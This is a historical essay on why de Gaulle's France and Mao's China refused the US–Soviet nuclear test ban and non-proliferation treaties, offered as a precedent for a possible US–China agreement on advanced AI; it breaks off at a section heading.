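# France and China against US–Soviet arms control, and what their refusal suggests for a US–China AI regime

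## The two treaties and the two states that refused them

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union, joined by Britain, sponsored two treaties that still underlie international law on nuclear weapons. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty or the Moscow treaty, forbids nuclear explosions everywhere except underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five states as having nuclear weapons and commits every other member to do without them. France under President Charles de Gaulle and the People's Republic of China under Mao Zedong refused both. Each government described the treaties as ways for the two superpowers to stay dominant. France and China joined the NPT in 1992. Neither has joined the Limited Test Ban Treaty, though *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* lists both as abiding by it.

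The episode is an imperfect precedent for a US–China agreement on AI. If Washington and Beijing agreed on limits for the most capable AI systems and then asked other states to accept them, governments with real technical capacity but no part in the drafting would have to decide whether to sign. France and China faced that decision twice over nuclear weapons. In the AI case, China would be one of the two states that drafted the terms.

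### What the Limited Test Ban Treaty bans

The treaty bans its parties from testing nuclear weapons or setting off "any other nuclear explosion" in the air, in space or under water, and from encouraging or taking part in anyone else's. The National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* reproduces the full text. The ban covers peaceful explosions because nobody could reliably tell them from weapon tests without extra controls. Underground explosions remain legal as long as no radioactive debris leaves the territory of the state that sets them off. The treaty does not limit the weapons a state may build or keep, and it has no provision for inspectors and no expiry date. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

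Concern about fallout drove the test ban negotiations. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), an introduction to declassified American records, counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. One American explosion at Bikini atoll in 1954 yielded about 15 megatons, almost double the forecast, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Talks on a ban began in May 1955 in a United Nations subcommittee of five states, including France.

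For most of the next eight years negotiators sought a ban on all tests, but the two sides could not agree on verification. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In 1958 a conference of experts at Geneva proposed a network of 170 to 180 control posts on land and ten on ships, and accepted that inspectors would still need to visit the sites of some events. The two sides then haggled over the number of visits. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three a year on its territory. American officials worked for a time with a figure of 20, then came down to seven. According to Burr and Montford, President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought the inspectors would be spies. He wrote in his memoirs that they would have found his country "in a relatively weak position".

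Leaving out underground tests settled the dispute, since both sides trusted their own instruments to detect explosions in the other three environments. Khrushchev proposed this on 2 July 1963, a year after rejecting the same idea from Washington and London. According to the official history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water*, American, Soviet and British delegations began work in Moscow on 15 July and initialled a text on 25 July, their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October. By then more than a hundred governments had signed.

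So the gap in the ban had a technical origin, but it affected states unequally. Underground testing cost more. After 1963 it became routine for the two powers that could best afford it, while a state just starting its programme would have had to pay for the more expensive method from its first test. Some of Kennedy's advisers recognised that a newcomer could still develop a bomb underground and doubted that the treaty would limit the spread of weapons, but they thought it was worth trying.

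### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires

The NPT took longer, and the United States and the Soviet Union drafted it more openly as a pair. Their delegates to the Geneva disarmament committee began private talks in the autumn of 1966 and had provisionally agreed on the core of the text by the end of the year. On 24 August 1967 they submitted separate but identical drafts. They followed with a joint draft on 11 March 1968 and sent the seventh version to the United Nations on 31 May, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. On 12 June the General Assembly voted to commend the text. Four states voted against it and 21, including France, abstained (roll-call in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency). The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, when 62 states signed, and entered into force on 5 March 1970.

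The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides states into two classes. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or acquire such weapons. Article III requires these states to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to bombs. Nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, although the United States and Britain offered to open most of their civil plants to safeguards.

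Most of what the other states received in return is in Articles IV and VI. Article IV affirms every party's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general disarmament. It obliges the parties only to negotiate, and sets no deadline or numerical targets.

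The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX(3) as one that had "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. The definition applies whether or not a state signs the treaty or other states approve of its status. France first tested a weapon in February 1960 and China in October 1964, so the American and Soviet drafters gave both the same legal standing as their own countries, though neither had taken part in the drafting and neither would sign. The cut-off date had passed before the two powers submitted their drafts, so no other government could rush a test to qualify. A state that first tested in 1967 or later could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

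By joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty as nuclear-weapon states, France and China would each have gained a veto over amendments to it. Article VIII requires any amendment to win the votes of a majority of the parties, including all nuclear-weapon states in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's board of governors.

The two treaties would thus have placed quite different demands on France and China. The Limited Test Ban Treaty's wording treats all parties alike, but it would have stopped France and China from testing in the atmosphere, which both went on to do for years. The NPT discriminates openly, but in their favour, and would have required little of them beyond a promise not to spread weapons. France made that promise anyway. Its delegate told the General Assembly in June 1968 that France would not sign but would behave "exactly as the States adhering to the Treaty". A simple interest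 in building bombs easily explains the refusals of 1963 but explains those of 1968 much less well.

### Where France and China stood

France was a nuclear power before either treaty existed. It conducted its first test on 13 February 1960, two more later that year and a fourth in April 1961. During this period, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were observing an informal testing pause that had begun in late 1958. In May 1961 the Soviet Union warned that further French tests might force it to resume its own. It resumed testing in September, although France had not tested again since the warning.

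The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the forum that later handled the NPT, opened in Geneva on 14 March 1962 with only seventeen delegations. France left its seat empty for years, arguing that the nuclear powers should settle nuclear disarmament among themselves and that the coming test ban would only confirm a monopoly. In the 1950s, by contrast, the French delegate Jules Moch had been one of the most active figures in the United Nations disarmament talks, as the French researcher Jean Klein points out in *Désarmement ou « Arms Control »* (1972).

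That afternoon the delegates accepted a joint American and Soviet proposal to rotate the daily chair among all members and to make the representatives of the United States and the Soviet Union permanent co-chairmen, whom each incoming chairman would normally consult about the next day's business. There was hardly any resistance. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the First Meeting* (1962) shows that India's delegate was quite content to leave the whole chairmanship to the two powers. The delegate of the United Arab Republic, as Egypt then called itself, found the arrangement lacking in some ways but did not pursue the matter.

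Since 1949 two governments had claimed to represent China, one in Beijing and one in Taipei, and the United Nations seated the one in Taipei until 1971. Taipei signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 23 August 1963 and ratified it the following May. It signed the NPT on the day it opened for signature and ratified it on 27 January 1970. The United States, a depositary (official record-keeper) for both treaties, therefore listed China as a party during years when the government that ruled nearly all Chinese territory rejected both. When Beijing joined the NPT in 1992, it called Taipei's signature and ratification "illegal and null and void", according to a note in the American status list, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The United States has recognised Beijing since 1979 but still regards the authorities on Taiwan as bound by the treaty.

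China also differed from France in timing. Mao's government had decided on a nuclear programme in the mid-1950s but did not test a bomb until 16 October 1964, fourteen months after the signing in Moscow. In 1963 the treaty's sponsors knew that China did not have the bomb but was close to getting it.

Beijing could have signed both treaties despite its exclusion from the United Nations. They were open to all states, and a government could sign in London, Moscow or Washington. East Germany, which the United States did not recognise, signed the test ban within three days of the Moscow ceremony. But China had no part in drafting either treaty. France's case is more mixed, because it chose to stay away from the Geneva committee but was not a party to the three-power talks in Moscow.

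### Three versions of the condominium charge

A condominium is joint rule by two powers over matters that concern others. To call the US–Soviet relationship of the 1960s a condominium is to accuse Washington and Moscow of running nuclear affairs together for their own benefit. That accusation can mean at least three things, some of which could be true while others are false.

It can be a claim that the two governments jointly set out to hold third states down. Only evidence that both had this purpose can support that claim. The American records contain some evidence of intent. Concern about a Chinese bomb was central to Kennedy's pursuit of a test ban, and he told his envoy Averell Harriman to sound out the Soviets on joint action against the Chinese programme. But Burr and Montford found that Khrushchev did not respond to the American hints. Soviet leaders were worried about a West German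 bomb instead. Both sides wanted fewer nuclear states, but they had different states in mind and so did not share a common plan.

A claim of joint benefit holds that the treaties left the two powers better placed relative to everyone else, whether or not they planned it. Klein argued along these lines in 1972, saying that agreements of this sort disarmed only the countries without the new weapon, while those that had it gave up nothing of consequence and consolidated their monopoly under cover of international law. The evidence for such a claim lies in the treaties' terms and effects. The critic has to show that the two powers gained at other states' expense, because both could also gain from a treaty that spared other countries fallout or a nuclear-armed neighbour.

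The charge of joint rule concerns who decides. The co-chairmanship at Geneva, the identical drafts of 1967 and the clauses on amendment all support it. The Limited Test Ban Treaty cannot be amended without the consent of its three original parties, and when other members convened a conference in January 1991 to extend it to underground tests, the United States made clear that it would block any amendment. But Britain holds the same veto over that treaty, so the power to block changes was not limited to the United States and the Soviet Union. Also, neither treaty could bind a state that stayed out, so France and China remained legally free to test. How much the other delegations could alter the NPT before the text was final is disputed. Klein thought the Geneva committee merely registered what the two powers had settled, while the U.S. Department of State describes successive revisions in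 response to the non-nuclear states.

The table gives the main dates. The last treaty in it, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground, and is not yet in force.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 13 February 1960 | France holds its first nuclear test |
| 14 March 1962 | The Geneva disarmament committee opens without France |
| 5 August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty |
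| 23 August 1963 | The government in Taipei signs it in China's name |
| 16 October 1964 | The People's Republic of China holds its first nuclear test |
| 1 January 1967 | Cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states under the NPT |
| 24 August 1967 | The United States and the Soviet Union submit identical NPT drafts |
| 12 June 1968 | The General Assembly commends the NPT; France abstains |
| 1 July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature; Taipei signs |
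| 5 March 1970 | The NPT enters into force |
| 1971 | Beijing takes China's seat at the United Nations |
| 9 March 1992 | China accedes to the NPT |
| 3 August 1992 | France accedes to the NPT |
| 11 May 1995 | The parties extend the NPT indefinitely |
| 24 September 1996 | The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opens; France and China sign |

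## Why de Gaulle's France refused

Charles de Gaulle rejected the Limited Test Ban Treaty at a press conference on 29 July 1963, four days after negotiators in Moscow initialled it and a week before the signing. In October his foreign ministry sent all its embassies a circular that quoted the press conference and explained his reasoning more fully. The ministry expected critics at the United Nations to attack France's planned nuclear tests and wanted its diplomats to have answers.

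### The case against the test ban

De Gaulle found it satisfactory that the Americans, Soviets and British would stop some of their tests. But he said the treaty changed nothing about "la terrible menace" that American and Soviet nuclear weapons held over the world. According to the Associated Press report in the Michigan Daily (1963), he added that none of the signatories had renounced using those weapons.

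The French Foreign Ministry's October circular, *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (1963), objected that the treaty provided for "ni destruction, ni limitation, ni contrôle" (no destruction, limitation or control) of any category of weapon. States with nuclear weapons could go on improving them underground and adding to their stockpiles, and the Americans already admitted to "tens of thousands" of warheads. Kennedy had also announced that he would keep test sites such as Johnston Island ready in case the United States needed to resume testing in the atmosphere. The circular concluded that the treaty's most obvious effect was to "cristalliser", or freeze, the American and Soviet arsenals at their existing level. That does not quite fit the circular's complaint that stockpiles could still grow, but the treaty did tend to freeze the two powers' lead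 over everyone else.

De Gaulle concluded that France would keep equipping itself with the "means of immeasurable destruction" that others had. He said that if France gave up its small force, its security and independence "would never more belong to her", in Time's translation. But France would do without nuclear weapons if the Americans and Russians ever destroyed and banned theirs.

The circular also explains why applying the same rule to everyone could be unfair. According to the officials, the Americans and Soviets had tested so often that they could stop atmospheric tests without endangering their security. France had set off four bombs in the atmosphere and did not yet have a hydrogen bomb. De Gaulle had made the point more drily in January, observing that the two powers usually talked of suspending tests just after they had finished a large series.

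De Gaulle was equally unimpressed by the number of governments that wanted to sign. In remarks that Time's *France* reported separately from the July press conference, he said that most of them had no means of testing anyway, so the treaty was "a little bit like asking someone not to swim across the Channel". This was fair for most signatories, but the governments that had agreed to sign by early August included India, Japan and Israel, and Israel was already working on a bomb.

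De Gaulle also proposed that the four nuclear powers meet before the end of the year to discuss practical steps, such as dismantling the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons. Jules Moch had already put this idea to the United Nations for France in October 1959. The ministry reasoned that disarmament should start with delivery vehicles because stocks of warheads had grown too large for anyone to hope to track them all down. It also wanted states to convert substantial amounts of their bomb material to peaceful use at the same time, under inspection. Foreign minister Couve de Murville (1961) had told his ambassador in Washington that France could not consider a halt to testing without decisive steps to convert existing stocks.

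De Gaulle's plan was serious, although he probably knew, as Time magazine thought, that nobody would take it up. It started with missiles and bombers, which are much easier to count than warheads, and the superpowers later chose the same starting point. On 1 July 1968, the day the NPT opened for signature, Washington and Moscow announced negotiations, which did not include France, to limit delivery vehicles.

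The French case was weakest on fallout. De Gaulle and his officials judged the treaty as a disarmament measure and found it empty, but concern about fallout had driven the negotiations from the start. The circular offered only reassurances that the Pacific test site was isolated, that the bombs would be small compared with Soviet ones of 50 megatons or more, and that Paris had every reason to be careful because 30,000 French nationals lived in the Polynesian islands. The officials also complained that nobody had made such a fuss about British tests in Australia, where the town of Watson lay about 100 kilometres from ground zero. They were defending the safety of French tests and did not address whether the world would be better off if everyone stopped testing.

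### Independence, the American guarantee and the memory of Yalta

De Gaulle had explained the thinking behind his refusal six months earlier, on 14 January 1963, at the press conference where he vetoed Britain's entry into the Common Market. He was asked about the Nassau agreement of December 1962, under which the United States would supply Britain with Polaris missiles for submarines assigned to NATO. Washington had offered France similar terms. *Conférence de presse de Charles De Gaulle* (Courrière, 1963), broadcast that day, records his reply: "La France entend avoir en propre sa défense nationale" (France means to have a national defence of its own). He accepted that France could not fight a major war alone and needed its allies, but said that alliances "n'ont pas de vertu absolue" (have no absolute virtue). His armed forces minister, Pierre Messmer, said years later in WGBH's *War and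 Peace in the Nuclear Age* that for de Gaulle, national independence meant a country commanding its own armed forces.

De Gaulle's doubts about the American guarantee went back to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, which showed that Soviet rockets would soon be able to reach American cities. Until then, the United States could threaten nuclear war on Europe's behalf at little risk to itself. Afterwards, an American president who carried out the threat might lose New York to save Paris or Bonn, and Le Rubicon's *Defense europeenne vers la fin dune dissuasion francaise chimiquement pure* (2024) recounts that de Gaulle did not think one would take that risk. In January 1963 he was more careful, saying that nobody, and in particular nobody in America, could tell whether, where, when or how far the United States would use its nuclear weapons to defend Europe. In the same answer he called those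 weapons the essential guarantee of world peace and praised Kennedy's resolve over Cuba, but he doubted that the weapons would cover every danger France might face.

American strategy made the disagreement worse. Kennedy's government was moving towards graduated response, which meant fighting with conventional forces for as long as possible before using nuclear weapons. The strategy could only work if one government decided when to escalate, and a French force under French orders would let a second government make that decision. Washington therefore had reasons to dislike the French bomb apart from any deal with Moscow.

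De Gaulle also feared that outsiders would settle Europe's future between them. The American, Soviet and British leaders had discussed the post-war order at Yalta in February 1945 without inviting France. He brought up "that lamentable conference" in July 1963, when he discussed a Soviet proposal for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe. He said France would not subscribe to an arrangement made "above her head".

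De Gaulle was too suspicious about the pact. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* records that on 23 July Kennedy ordered Harriman to insist on wording that would not seem to commit the West to a pact. Kennedy also assured de Gaulle in writing that the West would make no such commitment before the allies had consulted and agreed. De Gaulle had better grounds for complaint about the test ban itself. The Americans planned to give him Kennedy's letter about it shortly before they announced the initialling, and it reached the Élysée on 25 July, the day the treaty was initialled. Even Bohlen, the American ambassador in Paris, was uneasy about the priority given to Moscow. He warned in *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* that a "too single minded" pursuit of better relations with the Soviet Union would make the Atlantic alliance harder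 to manage.

### Kennedy's offer

As an inducement, Kennedy's letter also suggested that the United States might share any knowledge it already had that France hoped to gain from testing, so that France would not need to test. Since 1946 the McMahon Act had barred the American government from helping other countries build nuclear weapons. Britain later obtained an agreement to cooperate, but France did not, even after its first test. Georges-Henri Soutou, in *La France et la non-prolifération nucléaire* (2011), counts the resentment this caused among the reasons for both French refusals.

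The hints began in June, when Washington told Ambassador Charles Bohlen to let Couve de Murville know that any test ban would have to take account of "the needs of France", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Couve found this interesting. Bohlen, stressing that he spoke only for himself, told him it probably meant that the United States would discuss helping France if signing set back its technical progress.

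By 22 July officials had drafted a letter that mentioned making "the necessary technical information" available for the French programme. That day Under Secretary of State George Ball, in *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*, urged the president not to make the offer. He also summarised the other side's case, which was that de Gaulle would sign the treaty only if he got the technology that testing would have given him, that continued French testing would give the Soviet Union an excuse to leave the treaty, and that it seemed unfair to refuse France after helping Britain.

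Ball thought the danger to the treaty was exaggerated, because Khrushchev wanted the agreement and was less afraid of a French bomb than he might be of a German one. But he thought American nuclear help for France would do damage. Moscow would call it bad faith, and China would press the Soviet Union for the same kind of help. West Germany would have to accept permanent inferiority while American scientists worked with French ones. Other allies would learn that the best way to handle the Anglo-Saxons was "to be beastly to them". Poorer countries would see white nations sharing the bomb only with one another. Ball added that the offer alone would cause most of this damage, even if de Gaulle refused it.

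His main objection was that de Gaulle wanted the French force for the day when French policy ran contrary to American policy. He wrote that if Kennedy did make an offer, Kennedy should say from the outset that France would have to assign its force to NATO on terms at least as firm as Britain's. An immediate French refusal would be better than a vague "come-on" and a more furious refusal later.

Kennedy kept the offer but left it vague. Bohlen too had complained of the draft's "fuzziness", which he feared the French might one day use against the United States, but at the meeting on 23 July the president decided not to make the wording clearer. In the final text, *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, Kennedy wrote that his government would "explore alternatives which might make French testing in these three environments unnecessary". He asked de Gaulle to put off a decision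 until the three Western governments had talked. He named no technology or conditions, and admitted that there were political and technical problems to solve.

Four days later de Gaulle refused the treaty anyway. Kennedy had publicly indicated that the United States recognised France as an atomic power and might provide technology, depending on "what kind of a cooperative effort" France would make. Time reported that, in practice, France would have to accept some form of multilateral deterrent. De Gaulle had turned that down in January, and he wanted a bomb so that he would not depend on such arrangements. On 8 August, Ball (1963) advised Kennedy in *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* that the general would accept help only without political conditions, and that such help would damage American interests in Europe.

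If Ball was right, de Gaulle would have accepted the treaty in return for something Washington was unwilling to give. Kennedy never made an unconditional offer, so nobody found out. The failure therefore shows that France would not trade control of its weapons for technical data, but not that it would have refused the treaty whatever it received in return.

### Abstaining on the Non-Proliferation Treaty

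France dealt with the NPT more quietly, announcing early that it would not sign and staying out of the negotiations. In 1965, when the General Assembly voted 93 to 0 to call for a treaty "free of loopholes", France was one of five states that abstained.

*The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), a confidential paper that the French Foreign Ministry sent its diplomats shortly before the Assembly debated the final text, gives the most revealing account of France's reasons. The ministry wrote that the Americans and Soviets were working together to consolidate the world balance "under their dual control". The result would "consolidate nuclear monopolies and legalize discrimination between States" without disarming anyone. This is nearly the full condominium charge, and since the ministry was making it to its own diplomats, it can hardly have been just a line for public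 use.

Yet the officials also reported that Washington and Moscow had been deeply divided until the autumn of 1966, mainly over whether West Germany could share in a NATO nuclear force. They noted that the two powers had paid more attention to other states than in 1963, because this time the non-nuclear states would bear almost all the obligations. But they thought none of the resulting changes altered the structure the two powers wanted.

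On 12 June 1968 the French delegate, Armand Bérard, explained to the General Assembly why France would abstain. He said that the real issue for France was nuclear disarmament, and that his government meant neither to condemn the treaty nor to advise anyone to sign it. He then promised that France would behave exactly as the treaty's members would. The French Foreign Ministry's *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968) later reported that the nuclear powers had noted the promise with satisfaction. The ministry also believed that many non-nuclear delegations agreed with some of France's arguments but did not dare to make them. This is not the best evidence of what those delegations thought, because the ministry was assessing its own speech, but its account of heavy American and Soviet pressure on hesitant delegations makes the claim plausible.

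A week later France abstained again, this time in the Security Council. The NPT gave non-nuclear states no protection against nuclear attack, so its sponsors offered them a separate resolution on Council action if a nuclear-armed state attacked or threatened them. French officials had objected in April that this added nothing to duties already in the United Nations Charter, and that the idea of a nuclear "threat" was open to abuse. With Beijing shut out of the Council, the text also seemed aimed at China. The Council adopted it on 19 June as Resolution 255, by ten votes to none. Algeria, Brazil, India and Pakistan abstained along with France.

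### Principle and an unfinished arsenal

Soutou sees the main reason for both refusals as the weapons programme, into which de Gaulle had put an immense effort since returning to power in 1958. This is convincing for 1963, because France still needed to test in the open air. Its defence council had chosen a new test site in Polynesia on 27 July 1962, a year before the Moscow talks ended, because France would lose the Sahara under the agreements that ended the Algerian war. Signing would have meant giving up atmospheric tests in Polynesia before they had begun. Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Home, gave much the same explanation at the time, saying that the French were a long way behind and wanted to catch up.

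France had been asking since at least 1959 that real disarmament come first, so it did not invent that principle to justify its refusal in 1963. But it was already building a bomb by 1959, and a demand that the superpowers were sure to reject did not delay that work. Since principle and interest both favored refusing, we cannot tell from the decision which mattered more.

The NPT is a better test because it required so little of France. In February 1967 Francis Perrin, the head scientist of the French atomic energy commission, sent Couve de Murville a note on the treaty. The government had already decided against signing "for reasons of general policy" (Perrin 1967, *French foreign policy in terms of atomic armaments*). Perrin did not ask it to reconsider, but he listed what France was giving up. As a signatory, France would have had undisputed standing as a nuclear power, although its hydrogen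 bomb was still years away. Suppliers such as Canada would have had less reason to attach conditions to uranium. By staying out, France also risked difficulty obtaining plutonium for its Phénix reactor, which would need about a ton in 1970–71.

Soutou gives a second reason for France's refusal in 1968, which explains it better than the weapons programme does. De Gaulle could not accept a treaty that made states unequal in law. He also thought it unrealistic, because in the long run nobody could stop a determined country from building a bomb. Some contemporaries, apparently including officials in Washington, suspected hypocrisy: France could denounce the treaty while counting on it to keep Germany non-nuclear. Soutou disagrees. De Gaulle often said that the Germans could build a bomb whether or not they signed, and when Bonn moved towards signing, he saw a setback for his hope of a European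 defence independent of Washington. Perrin, however, openly wanted Germany to stay non-nuclear. Both attitudes existed in the French government, and it is hard to tell how much de Gaulle cared about preventing a German bomb. According to Vaïsse's *L'historiographie française relative au nucléaire* (2011), research on French nuclear history has declined since the mid-1990s, partly because scholars struggle to access the archives.

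De Gaulle's practice on the spread of nuclear weapons was already close to the treaty's rules. In June 1958 he stopped nuclear talks with West Germany and Italy, and he later ordered an end to French nuclear help to Israel, though Soutou doubts that officials fully obeyed. Perrin recommended a public promise along these lines in his 1967 note, more than a year before Bérard gave one. He argued that France would give up little by making it, because any new nuclear state would take more prestige from France than from the superpowers.

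France objected to two powers running the world, but at least some of the people who made its nuclear policy were comfortable with five doing so. Perrin thought it no accident that the five countries with nuclear weapons were also the five permanent members of the Security Council. He wrote that the same history and geography that had given them special responsibility for peace in 1945 had led each of them to the bomb. This limits how far the French refusal can be read as a defence of equality among states.

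## Why Mao's China refused

China had not yet tested a nuclear bomb in the summer of 1963, and its government attacked the Limited Test Ban Treaty on behalf of every country in the same position. It published its objections on 31 July, two days after de Gaulle's press conference and five days before the signing in Moscow. Its language was much rougher than de Gaulle's, and a good deal of it concerned the Soviet Union, still formally China's ally.

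### The statement of 31 July 1963

Beijing called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". Taiwan Review's *Agreement to Disagree* (1963), a Taipei source hostile to Beijing, reports that Beijing objected to separating an end to tests from the prohibition of the weapons. Beijing argued that this made it legal for three powers to keep making, stockpiling and using nuclear bombs. That is an exaggeration, because the treaty did not change the law on those activities, but French officials made much the same complaint that October.

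The government then accused the three powers of "attempting to consolidate their nuclear monopoly" and of binding the hands of the countries they threatened. "Monopoly" was imprecise, since France had been testing since 1960. The second charge was stronger, since the ban most constrained a state preparing its first test, as China was.

Beijing also cited Moscow's own earlier objections to a partial ban. In August 1962 the Soviet diplomat Kuznetsov had told the Geneva conference that such a ban would give the West a one-sided military advantage, because the United States could keep improving its weapons through underground tests. Khrushchev had said something similar in September 1961. The CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963) records that the Chinese statement recalled both remarks, and that Chinese media reprinted other Soviet criticisms of a limited ban in full. Beijing concluded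 that the Soviet leaders had betrayed their own people and were "allying with the United States to oppose China".

The statement ended with a rival plan, which Premier Zhou Enlai sent to the world's heads of government on 2 August. Peking Review (1963), Beijing's English-language weekly, printed his letter. All countries would promise not to use, make, test, stockpile, import or export nuclear weapons. They would destroy the existing weapons and the means of delivering them, and close the establishments that researched, tested and made them. Four measures would come first:

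- Countries would dismantle all military bases on foreign soil and bring home any nuclear weapons kept abroad.
- Nuclear-free zones would cover Central Europe, Africa, Latin America, and an Asian and Pacific region that included the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.
- Nobody would export or import nuclear weapons or the technical data for making them.
- All nuclear tests would stop, including those underground.

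A conference of every head of government in the world would discuss both the goal and the four measures.

The plan met each of Beijing's objections to the treaty. It covered weapons as well as tests, banned the underground tests that the treaty allowed, and gave non-nuclear countries a place in the negotiations. But it was hopeless as a basis for negotiation. Its nuclear-free zone included both the United States and the Soviet Union, so the superpowers would have had to remove nuclear weapons from their own territory as a preliminary step. Zhou's text also said nothing about inspection, even though eight years of talks on a full test ban had just failed over that issue. Washington dismissed the plan as sweeping and unrealistic, and Moscow called it propaganda.

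### The broken promise

The charge of betrayal went back to a Soviet promise of nuclear aid. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) traces the history of that promise using Chinese and Russian archives. Under an agreement of 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union was to give China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, sell it equipment for enriching uranium, and help it produce missiles and design a test site. Shen and Xia believe Khrushchev was rewarding Mao for backing him that summer, after rivals in the Soviet leadership tried to remove him.

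Moscow gave China extensive nuclear help but limited what it shared. It sent hundreds of nuclear specialists, perhaps more than a thousand, and told those who lectured on the bomb to keep to a 1951 design. Relations soured in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the government in Taipei, without consulting its ally. China then recovered an unexploded American Sidewinder missile. For months the Chinese put off Soviet requests to examine it, and they finally handed it over with a crucial part missing. Khrushchev decided to withhold the model bomb. According to one Russian recollection, the model and its papers sat in sealed railway cars under guard for about half a year.

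On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party leadership wrote to Beijing that it was suspending delivery of a sample nuclear weapon. The Soviet leaders cited the test ban talks in Geneva and warned that Western countries might wreck the effort to relax tensions if they learned of the transfer. They said the two sides could revisit the matter in two years. The Chinese later named their bomb project "596", after the year and month of the letter. By late August 1960 every Soviet nuclear specialist had gone home.

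This letter strongly supports the Chinese case. It shows that four years before the treaty, Moscow put an understanding with Washington and London ahead of a written promise to China, and told China so. Beijing used this against Moscow in August 1963, when, as Time reported, it said that Khrushchev had broken his word in order to bring President Eisenhower "a gift" before their meeting at Camp David. In Shen and Xia's account, which is less favorable to China, Khrushchev had turned against delivery because of Jinmen and the missile, so the Geneva talks were at least partly an excuse. He also meant the suspension as a warning at first, and other military aid continued.

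The quarrel led Beijing to make a legal claim that Moscow could not accept arms control obligations on China's behalf. *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* (Sinha, 1964), a report for India's foreign ministry, quotes a series of memoranda that China sent to Moscow while the Soviets were considering a test ban. In them, China insisted that the Soviet government must not "act for China" by promising that China would not make nuclear weapons. Moscow had once agreed, telling Beijing in March 1957 that any obligations for China under an arms reduction treaty "must be studied with the participation of the People's Republic of China".

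The treaty could not bind China, but by signing it the Soviet Union gave up the right to help an ally carry out a banned test. This made little practical difference to China, since Soviet specialists had left three years earlier. But Moscow had called its suspension of nuclear aid temporary, and the treaty turned it into a commitment to the United States, China's main enemy.

Moscow answered that China did not need a bomb because Soviet weapons protected it. At an anti-nuclear conference in Hiroshima that August, the Soviet delegate Yuri Zhukov claimed that his country had saved China from attack more than once. The Chinese delegate called this an insult and said China could not trust such protection. Yet on 12 August Zhou assured Pakistan's ambassador that the Sino-Soviet alliance would come into effect if the United States attacked China, because the decision belonged to the Soviet people,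 not to Khrushchev alone. De Gaulle's attitude to the American guarantee was rather similar. Both governments said they could not rely on a superpower's protection but still counted on it to some extent.

The People's Daily, the Chinese party newspaper, called the treaty "a U.S.-Soviet alliance against China pure and simple" on 3 August. The American government denied any collusion, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. But Kennedy had tried to interest Khrushchev in joint action against the Chinese programme. American officials also noted, in a paper now at the National Security Archive, that Moscow's main arguments against a Chinese bomb were largely the same as Washington's.

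### Looking for support in Asia and Africa

Chinese diplomats took their case to governments that had no bomb and no prospect of one. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963), Foreign Minister Chen Yi began by telling Pakistan's ambassador, N. A. M. Raza, China's own position: "China cannot sign it because this treaty is targeted against us." He hoped Pakistan would not sign either, or would at least attach conditions.

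Raza replied that staying out would cause legal and technical difficulties. Pakistan would sign while declaring that the treaty would become worthless unless a ban on underground tests and the destruction of all nuclear weapons followed. Chen accepted this politely. He asked Pakistan to help expose the dangers of a nuclear and political monopoly, above all an American and Soviet one, and of the United States possibly giving nuclear weapons to India, which had fought a border war with China the year before. Zhou added that China's goal was "the real independence of the people of Asia, Africa, and Latin America", and that it opposed Soviet "great power chauvinism" as well as American control.

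Chinese leaders also used the monopoly argument in private. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) reports that China's envoy made it directly to the Americans at their regular talks in Warsaw on 7 August. These private statements reveal less than the French ministry's confidential paper of 1968, which officials wrote for their colleagues. Chen and Zhou were trying to influence Pakistan's decision, and the warning about India suited their listener.

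The campaign mostly failed. As the signatures came in that August, only Albania, North Korea and North Vietnam had joined China in formally announcing they would not sign. Nepal, Ceylon, Cambodia and Indonesia hesitated, and Time magazine suggested they were wary of angering Beijing. Most of the countries without nuclear weapons, which China claimed to be defending, wanted the treaty.

### The bomb and the promise not to use it first

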